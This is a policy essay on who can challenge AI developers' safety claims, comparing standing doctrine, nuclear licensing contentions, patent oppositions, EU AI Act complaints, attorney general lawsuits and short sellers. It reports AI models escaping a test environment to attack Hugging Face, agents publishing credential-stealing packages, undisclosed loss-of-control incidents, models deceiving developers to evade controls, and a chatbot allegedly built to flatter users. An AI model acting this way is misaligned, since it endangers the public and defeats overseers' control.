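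The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, so they had to show that the FDA's decision would injure them. They argued that looser rules would cause more complications, which might force them to complete abortions in an emergency against their consciences. The Court answered that federal law lets doctors refuse to take part, and that the plaintiffs had not identified any doctor forced to do so since 2000. The doctors also said that treating patients with complications would take up their time and raise their insurance costs, but the Court found this too speculative. It added that the law had never let doctors contest a looser safety rule just because more injured people might come to emergency rooms.

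The associations argued instead that the FDA's decision had made them spend money on their own studies of the drug and on petitions and public education. The Supreme Court replied that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". By the same reasoning, a nonprofit that spent a year testing a frontier model and found its safeguards useless could not count the cost of that research as an injury, even if the research was excellent.

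The Court rejected the suggestion that these plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody would. It did not find that nobody could sue, but it held that this possibility did not give the doctors standing. Some questions, it said, may be left to "the political and democratic processes". The Court noted that the plaintiffs did not make or sell mifepristone or sponsor a competing drug, and it listed competitors among the people whom light regulation of a business can injure. A rival company that wants to protect its sales may therefore have standing when a doctor who sincerely thinks a drug is dangerous does not.

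The Court had better reasons for requiring a personal stake than the idea that it sharpens the argument. If anyone could sue whenever they thought the government had broken the law, judges would be supervising every agency. A stranger's lawsuit can also take a decision away from the people it affects most, who may prefer to leave things as they are or to argue differently. The mifepristone case also gives some reason for caution about committed opponents. In February 2024 the publisher Sage, citing flawed methods and undeclared ties to groups opposed to abortion, retracted two studies that the first judge had relied on. The researchers contested the retractions. But the standing test would have excluded the doctors even if their evidence had been sound.

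Opponents of the drug could also petition the FDA. Associations did so in 2002 and 2019, and the agency refused both times. A petition puts the challenge before the same body that made the decision, and a petitioner who wants a court to review the refusal must again show an injury.

### Nuclear licensing and the specific objection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds hearings on applications to build and run reactors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of General Applicability*, as of July 2026, a person with an interest in a case can join only if they show standing and submit at least one acceptable "contention", meaning a specific point of fact or law that the hearing should settle.

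To show standing, a person describes their property, financial or other interest and how the decision could affect it. For decades the Commission presumed that people who lived within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor had such an interest. That presumption is far more generous than requiring each neighbor to prove that an accident is likely.

The requirements for a contention are stricter. The contention must fall within the scope of the case and bear on a finding the Commission must make. The challenger has to explain its basis, list the supporting facts or expert opinions and their sources, and identify the exact parts of the application in dispute. If the application leaves out something the law requires, the challenger can point to the omission instead. The usual deadline is 60 days after public notice. A later filing has to rest on new and materially different information.

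This rule would immediately rule out the objection "the assistant is dangerous" to the imaginary chat assistant. The laboratory instructor's objection to the virology exam could qualify if it identified the page of the safety case that relies on the exam and included the instructor's expert opinion in support. The outside reviewers who found no definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's safety case could have challenged that as an omission if some rule required a definition. Before the hearing, these challengers would only have to show that there was a real dispute to resolve, not prove their point.

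Several provisions relax the test. A state with a reactor inside its borders doesn't have to show standing, though it still needs a contention. Once another person has passed both parts of the test, the Commission may also admit someone without standing who asks to join, and it counts in their favor if they would help build a sound record. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets the Commission set up a procedure for people who need to see sensitive information before they can write a contention. AI developers often cite security to justify withholding evidence, and this provision suggests that a regulator could give a serious challenger controlled access early instead of rejecting the challenge for lack of detail.

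Someone who is refused a part in an agency's proceeding can also lose the right to challenge the agency's decision in court. *NRC v. Texas*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, concerned a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state had sent the Commission critical comments, and Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, had asked to join the proceeding and been refused. Both then sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to issue the license. By six votes to three, the Court held that only a "party" to the Commission's proceeding could bring such a suit, and that neither comments nor a failed request to join made someone a party. Fasken could ask a court to review the refusal, but had already done so and lost. The Court did not decide whether the license was lawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, would have let both sue.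 Under an AI law that copied this arrangement, the regulator's decision about who may take part would also determine who could later take the regulator to court.

Congress and the White House have pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to move faster. The agency has announced a three-track system meant to finish most contested cases in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Under the new rule, hearings start as soon as practicable after the Commission admits a contention, instead of after the agency's staff complete their technical review. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects this to require more work earlier in a case (*Up & Atom*). An earlier draft, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), would also have separated the rulings on standing and contentions,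 which the law firm Pillsbury describes as an attempt to save effort.

Faster reactor licensing helps the applicant, but shorter deadlines are hardest on challengers who have to find experts and money after they learn of the application. They still have time to object before the reactor runs. Congress has not created a comparable license for AI models, so a developer can release a model before any decision-maker hears an objection.

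### Patents that anyone may oppose

Under the European Patent Convention, any person may oppose a patent within nine months of its grant. An opponent pays a fee and explains in writing why the patent should not exist, for example because someone had already published the invention. The European Patent Office does not ask what the opponent stands to gain. A panel of its own examiners decides, and the losing side can appeal.

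Someone who opposes a European patent can act as a front for another party. In 1999, the European Patent Office's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, ruled that this does not by itself make an opposition inadmissible, except in cases of abuse, such as when the front acts for the patent's owner. Using a front can help firms that would otherwise stay silent for fear of retaliation from a patent owner who is also their supplier. In AI, a company whose product depends on a developer's model might want the same protection before disputing that developer's safety claim.

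Patent examiners lose little when an opponent's identity is hidden, because they can check most of the evidence themselves. An article published before the patent application defeats a claim to novelty regardless of who found it or who paid for the search. Readers of a safety case can likewise check a gap in its reasoning, or a failure that anyone can reproduce with the same prompts, without knowing who reported it. But they have to trust an expert's judgment about how much a model would help a terrorist, so they would want to know who was paying the expert.

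Challengers don't need a stake in a European patent to oppose it, yet they opposed only about 3 to 5 percent of newly granted patents during the 2010s. The European Patent Office upheld roughly three in ten of the challenged patents unchanged, upheld about four in ten in a narrower form, and revoked the rest. Challengers were therefore at least partly right more often than not. These results don't show that most European patents are defective, because opponents choose patents that look weak or that block a valuable market.

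AI safety claims would probably attract more challengers per claim than patents do. The patent office grants tens of thousands of patents a year, and each matters to a handful of companies. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, but hundreds of millions of people use their products or have strong opinions about them. A fee and a requirement to give written reasons may keep out casual complaints about a valve patent, but a campaign group could easily help thousands of supporters file against a new chatbot. A rule that lets anyone challenge AI safety claims would need something closer to the nuclear contention requirement, and a way to combine duplicate objections.

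### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act provides three routes for challenges, one open to anyone, one to an interested group, and one to independent experts. Under Article 85, any person or organization with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a body that enforces product safety rules in a member state. The complainant need not have been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling.

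This route suits a complaint about a product better than one about the safety analysis behind a frontier model. Only the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can complain to the Commission's AI Office. They must state the facts, the provision they think the developer broke and their reasons. These companies see how the model behaves in real products, but they also depend on the developer for access to it.

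Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if no harm has occurred. This route comes closest in the Act to a direct test of a safety claim. Complaints under Articles 85 and 89 have to allege a breach of the Act, and a developer could comply with its duty to assess risks and still reach the wrong conclusion. The AI Office may investigate after an alert, but the Act does not oblige it to.

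All three routes depend on somebody learning of a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. LawAI doubts that the Act's wording required it to, because the definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in didn't damage any. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which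 tried to steal users' credentials.

### Attorneys general and the laws against misleading claims

In the United States, the laws written for frontier AI leave enforcement to state attorneys general. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

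The attorney general can use the ban on misleading statements to challenge a safety claim directly, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that knew about a failed test and claimed success could be liable, while one that reasonably misread weak evidence would not be, however dangerous its model. The law therefore makes it easier to challenge a developer's honesty and care than its conclusion. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on the state's attorney general and gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

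California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53 without proving an injury, but the law is much weaker at alerting the state to dangers that might prompt one. LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incidents" developers must report require physical harm. The theft of a model, or its escape from the developer's control, counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The category for catastrophic harm begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI wants developers to report escapes and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not harm follows. The governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law.

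Older consumer-protection laws have produced more lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

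The suits combine a challenge to a safety claim with allegations of harm. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. To prove this, a state would need evidence of what OpenAI told the public and what testing it did, and the injuries would help to show why any gap between the two mattered. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. All the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer. A lawsuit can punish a company for a safety claim about a model it has since replaced, but the public learns little from it about the company's claims for the new model.

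California sued OpenAI separately on November 16, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). He also blames the attack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state only has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, and a court that accepted it could order the company to change how it tests its models.

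The complaint also shows that an official can learn things a company hasn't made public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. Bonta's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, at the end of September. An outside researcher relying on OpenAI's published documents might not have learned about the other incidents.

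California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, along with any profits from the alleged violations. The total would depend on how a court counted the violations. Counting a thousand misleading statements would bring penalties of at most $5 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but counting one violation for each of a million users could bring penalties of up to $5 billion.

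Until 2004, any Californian could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers sued large numbers of small businesses, including car repair shops, over minor violations and then offered to settle for cash. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The attorney general and certain other public lawyers can still sue without having suffered a loss. California's experience shows the danger of an open rule that lets challengers collect settlements before anyone has examined the merits. Challengers have less to gain under the European patent system's open rule, since they can have a patent revoked but win no damages.

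The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law nationally, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. The FTC can act against a claim that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It has also long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which is close to the logic of a safety case. A developer that advertised a safeguard as effective without adequate tests could therefore be breaking the law even if the safeguard happened to work. Private citizens can send the FTC information, but they can't enforce the law themselves. Rival companies have a separate federal right to sue over false advertising.

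### Users who have suffered harm

People who have been harmed, or their families, pass the injury test most easily. Newsroom America counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI. One of the best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August 2025, arguing that the product was defective and the company negligent.

Such a family has to show that a fault in the product or in the company's conduct caused the injury, and the safety claim is part of the evidence. The Raines allege that OpenAI limited its safety testing of one model to about a week to release it ahead of a Google announcement. If a case goes far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal test results and question employees under oath, which few independent evaluators can do. The plaintiffs also know what the product did to one person, which a company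 that tests for average behavior may have missed.

Plaintiffs in these suits examine the safety claims most closely related to the injury. If a model encouraged a family's son to kill himself, the family has good reason to investigate how the company tests for suicidal conversations, but no reason to ask whether the same model could help an amateur grow a virus. The suits also come after the harm, and a settlement can end them before any evidence becomes public.

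A company can be an injured party too. Attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Xinhua reports that they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face would have little trouble showing injury and cause if it sued OpenAI. But it could also settle or do nothing, and it would decide based on its own losses and business relationships, which may have little to do with the danger to everyone else.

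### Risks that belong to everyone

The injury test works worst for the dangers that frontier developers describe in their safety cases. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people somewhere in the world. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, more than that of many products governments have banned. But the average person's yearly risk is only about 1 in 8 million, because the risk is spread over eight billion people. Nobody can show that the disaster will probably injure them soon, and it may be hard to tell who is most at risk.

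An injury shared by many people can still give each of them standing to sue if each is actually harmed. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts contest the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars because the state was losing coastline to rising seas, even though climate change affects the entire planet. Someone contesting an AI safety decision over a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no comparable loss to show as evidence.

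A large organization can sometimes gain the right to sue by adding up its members' small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, contest a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert had put each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the group had nearly half a million members, so the court could expect two to four of them to develop the disease. Cancer from a chemical strikes people more or less independently, so a big enough membership makes at least one injury nearly certain. This reasoning would not work for the AI disaster, because a bigger membership would raise the number of victims without making the disaster any more likely. In 999 years out of 1,000, none of the group's members would die, and in the remaining year about 60 would die together.

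Waiting for proof of injury also removes much of the point of a challenge. A court can compensate a patient for a bad drug and order the maker to change the label, but once a model's weights (the files that let anyone run it) are released, no order can recall every copy.

In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court replied that elected officials can act on behalf of everyone. Recent events partly support this argument. Attorneys general went to court over the Hugging Face attack within months, without having to find an injured client, and California's investigators obtained information that no private challenger had. State suits can also change how a company behaves. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

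But officials have interests of their own. Most state attorneys general must win elections, and stories about injured teenagers move voters more than a dispute over whether a biology exam measures the right skill. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, as Newsroom America notes, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. An official may also hesitate to confront a company that employs many people in the state. The suits so far have followed deaths and a cyberattack, and none began because someone found a flaw in a safety case before the model caused harm.

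A citizen who found such a flaw could report it to an attorney general, the FTC or the AI Office, but could not force any of them to act. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to pursue a possible violation. Officials could keep control of enforcement but be required to answer in writing any objection as specific and well supported as a contention in a nuclear licensing case must be. That would let someone without an injury get a response and leave a public record if the official turned out to be wrong.

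## Short sellers who attack safety claims

A short seller can attack a company's safety claim without asking a court or an agency for a hearing. If investors believe the criticism, the share price falls and the short seller profits.

### How a short seller makes money

Suppose a listed company makes the imaginary chat assistant, and its shares trade at $50. A short seller borrows a million shares from a large investor, such as a pension fund, and sells them for $50 million. The short seller now owes the lender a million shares, whatever they cost later. It spends $500,000 on virologists and testers, who get the assistant to help with a dangerous virus, and publishes their results. The price falls 10 percent, to $45. The short seller buys a million shares for $45 million and returns them. It keeps $5 million, or $4.5 million after paying for the investigation, minus the lender's fee. In practice,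 a short seller usually does much of the research before borrowing any shares.

The short seller stands to gain $5 million, so it will pay for a $500,000 investigation if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of success. The university laboratory in the earlier example would not pay for it even if success were certain, because it stood to gain only $200,000.

However, the short seller's payment depends on the share price, not on whether the report is true. If the testers find a real danger but the share price doesn't move, the short seller loses $500,000. If the price rises 10 percent because of unrelated good news, it loses $5.5 million. If it skips the investigation, invents a danger and buys back the shares before anyone disproves the story, the same 10 percent fall earns it the full $5 million.

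Most short sellers keep their research to themselves and wait for the price to fall, but activist short sellers publish theirs. Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian argued in 2016 that publishing helps small funds that can't borrow enough shares, or wait long enough, to correct a price through their own trading. These funds persuade the existing owners to sell instead. In the 124 campaigns Ljungqvist and Qian studied, prices fell on publication and kept falling over the following months, which suggests the reports usually contained real information.

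### What keeps false reports in check

A short seller who knowingly lies about a company to move its share price commits securities fraud, and the company can also sue for defamation. But Reuters' *Short & distort?* reports that legal cases against short sellers are rare, because American law protects free speech and companies hesitate to invite scrutiny from regulators. A careful short seller can also avoid stating anything false by writing of "allegations" and "concerns".

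Reputation matters to a short seller who publishes under a real name and wants investors to believe the next report, but it matters less to a hidden backer. Institutional Investor's *The Dark Money Secretly Bankrolling Activist Short Sellers* describes hedge funds that short a stock and then give their research to activists for free, hoping a damning report will lower the price.

The company can rebut a short seller's report, and other investors can buy the shares if they think the price has fallen too far. If the price recovers before the short seller buys back, the short seller loses the profit. But a rebuttal may take days or weeks to prepare, especially when it requires technical tests, and a short seller can close a position within hours. A false report is therefore much less likely to be profitable when its publisher has to hold the position for a long time.

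### Pacemakers and sudden acceleration

St. Jude Medical made pacemakers and defibrillators and monitored them through Merlin@home, a transmitter in the patient's house. In 2016 a small security research company, MedSec, concluded that attackers could interfere with the implants. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer first. MedSec instead took its findings to Muddy Waters, a short-selling firm run by Carson Block, in return for a share of the profits.

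Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016, warning that St. Jude could lose nearly half its revenue for about two years while it repaired the devices. St. Jude's shares fell about 5 percent that day. The company denied the allegations and, according to JD Supra, sued Muddy Waters for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan reproduced some of the error messages that MedSec had presented as signs of a successful attack, and said the messages could have an innocent cause.

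On January 9, 2017, the FDA confirmed that the devices had security flaws, as Fornell (2017) reported in *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*. An intruder could have changed the commands sent to an implant and quickly drained its battery, although nobody had reported harm to a patient (American Hospital Association, 2017). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, credited MedSec with finding one of the flaws in the transmitter. St. Jude confirmed that flaw and wrote new software, which another security company checked.

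According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, MedSec said that serious problems remained, including a way to send unauthorized commands, while the FDA judged that the benefits of continued use outweighed the risk. In August 2017 St. Jude issued a second fix, this time for the pacemakers. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* explains that the new software required any device trying to communicate with a pacemaker to prove it was authorized. The FDA classed this as a recall, covering about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients kept their implants, and a clinic could install the software in a few minutes.

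Muddy Waters was therefore right about the danger but wrong about its commercial consequences. Abbott, a larger medical company, had agreed to buy St. Jude before the report came out, and it completed the purchase in January 2017 at close to the pre-report share price. Anyone who had stayed short until the FDA confirmed the flaws would have earned little, so the profits went to those who bought back early.

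In an April 2017 letter to Abbott, the FDA wrote that a consultant hired by St. Jude had identified a security weakness in the company's defibrillators in 2014, long before MedSec's work. The agency also wrote that St. Jude had not properly included the finding in its own risk assessments. Patients and doctors heard nothing about the consultant's work, whereas MedSec and Muddy Waters had a financial reason to make their findings public.

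In a second case, Brian Sparks asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in December 2019 to recall Tesla's cars, alleging that a defect made them accelerate without warning. Sparks held a short position in Tesla's stock when he filed, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*. Federal law lets interested people petition NHTSA for an investigation, and NHTSA must grant or deny the request. The agency didn't require Sparks to have suffered an injury, but it set aside his first letter, from September 2019, because he had left out his name and address.

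NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) reports that over the following year the agency's staff reviewed 217 crashes, 203 of which Sparks had identified from drivers' complaints, and obtained recorded data for 118. They found that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, and saw no sign that a fault in a car had caused it to accelerate. In 97 percent of the unintended-acceleration crashes with data, the driver had pushed the accelerator at least 85 percent of the way down, and in 90 percent the driver had not braked at all. About half of the crashes happened during the driver's first six months with the car.

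Sparks had also submitted a paper by an engineer, Ronald Belt, who argued that a faulty switch could make the brake pedal act as an accelerator. Belt based this explanation on a crash report in which Tesla's software had reversed the sign of the acceleration figures, so the car seemed to slow down when it was speeding up. Other figures in the same report, including the car's speed, contradicted the reversed ones. Tesla has since corrected the software. Sparks considered another of the incidents especially strong evidence because the driver had been outside the car, but NHTSA concluded that the parked vehicle had slid down a snowy driveway.

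The evidence against Sparks's theory is strong, although NHTSA's conclusion depends heavily on records Tesla supplied and the agency had no crash data for 99 of the 217 incidents. For a Model 3 crash that it examined closely, the agency compared Tesla's log with the car's separate crash recorder and a video, and the three records nearly matched.

Muddy Waters and Sparks both stood to gain from a fall in the share price, so a financial stake doesn't explain why one challenge was good and the other bad. They differed in their evidence. MedSec could take the devices apart and test them, while Sparks had drivers' accounts and an outsider's reading of one incomplete record. In both cases, the decisive step was an investigation by an agency with engineers and access to the company. A rule against challengers with money at stake would have spared NHTSA a year of work on a mistaken theory, but it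 would also have kept out MedSec's findings.

### Who exposes corporate misconduct

Short sellers expose only a minority of known corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against large American companies, then removed dismissed suits, suits settled for less than $3 million and others that looked weak. This left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. The companies had settled nearly all of these cases without admitting wrongdoing. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem.

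Of 216 corporate frauds, 64 were exposed by the company's own governance. Among the other 152, employees exposed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, regulators outside finance 13 percent, auditors about 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, 7 percent. Business Ethics (2010) puts the short sellers' share at 15 percent. That figure is partly inferred from unusual short positions taken before each fraud emerged, which the researchers looked for because a short seller may prefer to tip off a journalist and stay anonymous.

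Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of finding evidence. Employees come across it in their ordinary work, while a short seller has to search for it among thousands of honest companies. An employee may therefore expose a fraud despite having much less to gain. Access to inside information made a given kind of person 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud. This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements, which suggests that outsiders can overcome the difficulty of searching when the stakes are high enough.

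Money also influenced employees. A federal law pays people who report fraud against the government between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Those who won awards received $46.7 million on average. But unlike short sellers, who risk only money, employees who report fraud risk their jobs. Of those whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

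Short sellers sometimes bet against a fraudulent company well before the fraud becomes public. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had disciplined for misstating their finances. In a 2010 paper, they reported that short selling rose steadily during the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose most in the worst cases. Misconduct was also discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. This is good evidence that short sellers can tell a serious fraud from a minor one, but the study covered only proven misconduct, so it can't show how often they bet against honest companies.

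All of these studies concern financial wrongdoing, which obviously affects a company's value. A false safety claim may affect it much less.

### Pseudonyms and quick profits

Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, looked for signs that some short sellers were misleading the market. He studied 1,720 negative articles about medium-sized and large companies that pseudonymous authors wrote between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their analysis. He matched these with similar articles by authors using their real names. After the pseudonymous articles, stock prices tended to fall and then rebound sharply within days. Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per article.

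Mitts also examined trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and call options, which gain value when it rises. Traders bought unusual numbers of puts just before the pseudonymous articles appeared, and trading in calls increased two to five days later, before or during the rebound. Few people apart from the author and the author's contacts could have known that an article was coming. Mitts acknowledges that he can't prove the authors made the trades.

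In November 2016, for example, an article by an author called "SkyTides" accused Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, of paying off a whistleblower. The only evidence was that a court had sealed some documents in a former employee's lawsuit, from which the author guessed that the two sides had settled. Somebody had bought a large number of put options on Insulet the day before the article came out. The shares fell from $35.21 to $32.77 within three days but were above their old price by December 5.

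Mitts uses a model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque to explain why investors keep listening to unknown authors. Suppose a share will be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal chances, so it trades at 50 cents. An honest author's information is right 90 percent of the time. A dishonest author lies half the time, which makes their reports uninformative. If investors think a new author has an even chance of being honest, they treat the report as 70 percent reliable, the average of 90 and 50, and a negative report lowers the price to 30 cents. Once investors know an author is dishonest, the same report has no effect. But the author can publish another negative report under a new name, and the price will again fall to 30 cents.

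In *Distorting the Shorts*, Carson Block of Muddy Waters (2022) rejects Mitts's conclusions. He argues that Mitts's own data show that investors mostly regard pseudonymous short sellers as correct, and that the short sellers' trading doesn't cause the price falls. Both men have an interest in the dispute. Block earns a living from short selling, and Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller’s Confession, and a Columbia Professor Offer* reports that companies targeted by short sellers hired Mitts as a consultant. A rebound doesn't prove that a report was false, since investors can overreact to accurate news. The well-timed options trades are harder to explain as honest mistakes, but they show only that somebody planned to profit from a brief fall, not that the accusations were invented.

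Prosecutors charged Andrew Left, whom investors knew well, over the same kind of quick trade. He published recommendations as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On June 1, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of a securities fraud scheme and 12 related counts, and acquitted him of four others. He made at least $21 million from the scheme between 2018 and 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*.

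One of the trades was a bet that the chipmaker Nvidia's stock would rise. In November 2018 Left bought options that would expire within three days. He then told his followers that Citron was buying the stock, which was trading at about $144, and that he expected it to reach $165 before it fell to $120. Less than two hours later, with the price around $150, he sold everything he had bought before the post, for a profit of at least $960,000.

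Prosecutors objected to what Left told the public about his own trading. His disclaimer said that he might trade at any time, although he already intended to close his positions quickly. Left replied that nobody had accused him of lying, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. Prosecutors did not base the case on false statements about the companies, and regulators later pursued some of Left's targets for fraud, as the law firm Fenwick notes.

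Left asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form, which included a charge that was not part of the trial (Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026)). In late August he planned to appeal after his sentencing, which the judge had set for August 31.

Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* reports that Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, expects the verdict to scare short sellers into silence. Some short sellers have instead changed their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it would start closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has since added "possibly all" (Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*). Some of these firms' investors are waiting for the appeal before deciding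 whether to keep funding them. If they withdraw, the verdict will reduce the number of careful investigations as well as quick trades.

### Betting against an AI developer

Short sellers need to borrow shares, and a private company's shares don't trade on an exchange. They can bet against a listed company that owns or invests in an AI developer, but any one safety claim then has very little effect on the share price. Suppose a flaw in a safety case would cost a $3 trillion parent company $2 billion in lost sales. Its shares should fall by less than 0.1 percent, and a $50 million short position would earn about $33,000, far less than a $500,000 investigation would cost.

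In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. Once its shares trade, a short seller will be able to bet against the company directly, and a failure in one of its main models could move the price by several percent. Short selling might be difficult at first because employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, so few shares are available and borrowing them can be expensive.

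Going public also gives critics new statements to examine. American companies must file a registration statement before they sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if it is misleading. In a case against the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion in such a document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts that undercut it. If an AI developer wrote that it believed its safeguards were effective but didn't mention an internal test in which they had failed, a short seller who learned of the test could warn investors about both the safeguards and possible lawsuits. But companies protect themselves by listing what might go wrong, so a short seller has less to reveal about a developer that has already warned investors of catastrophic misuse.

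Short sellers could test some safety claims much as MedSec tested pacemakers. Anyone with an account can try to get dangerous answers from a public chatbot, although the developer may close the account. Claims about models that a company uses only internally are much harder to check from outside. An employee might know the truth, but a short seller who trades on a confidential tip risks prosecution for insider trading.

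Short sellers have the least incentive to investigate the largest risks. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and investors think its new model is harmless. A short seller discovers that the model carries the risk imagined in the previous section, a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing a million people, and that such a disaster would also bankrupt the company. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even if every investor believed the short seller and reasoned perfectly, the company's value should fall by only a thousandth, or $500 million. A $50 million short position would earn $50,000, and ordinary daily price movements would hide the change. Yet if preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the expected harm to the public is $10 billion, 20 times the loss to shareholders.

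Waiting for the disaster would be a worse bet. At an annual fee of 3 percent, borrowing $50 million of shares costs $1.5 million a year. If the company collapsed, the short seller would gain $50 million, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worth only $50,000. The disaster might also kill the short seller or close the exchange before they could collect.

A short seller has more reason to investigate if proof of the danger would cost the company money before any disaster. St. Jude's investors had to worry about an FDA recall and a canceled takeover, though no patient had come to harm. If a regulator could stop an AI developer from selling a model after someone found a serious flaw in its safety case, the share price might fall 10 percent, and the same investigation would again earn $4.5 million. The penalties under California's SB 53 would barely affect the share price of a company worth hundreds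 of billions of dollars.

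## Competitors who challenge a rival's safety claims

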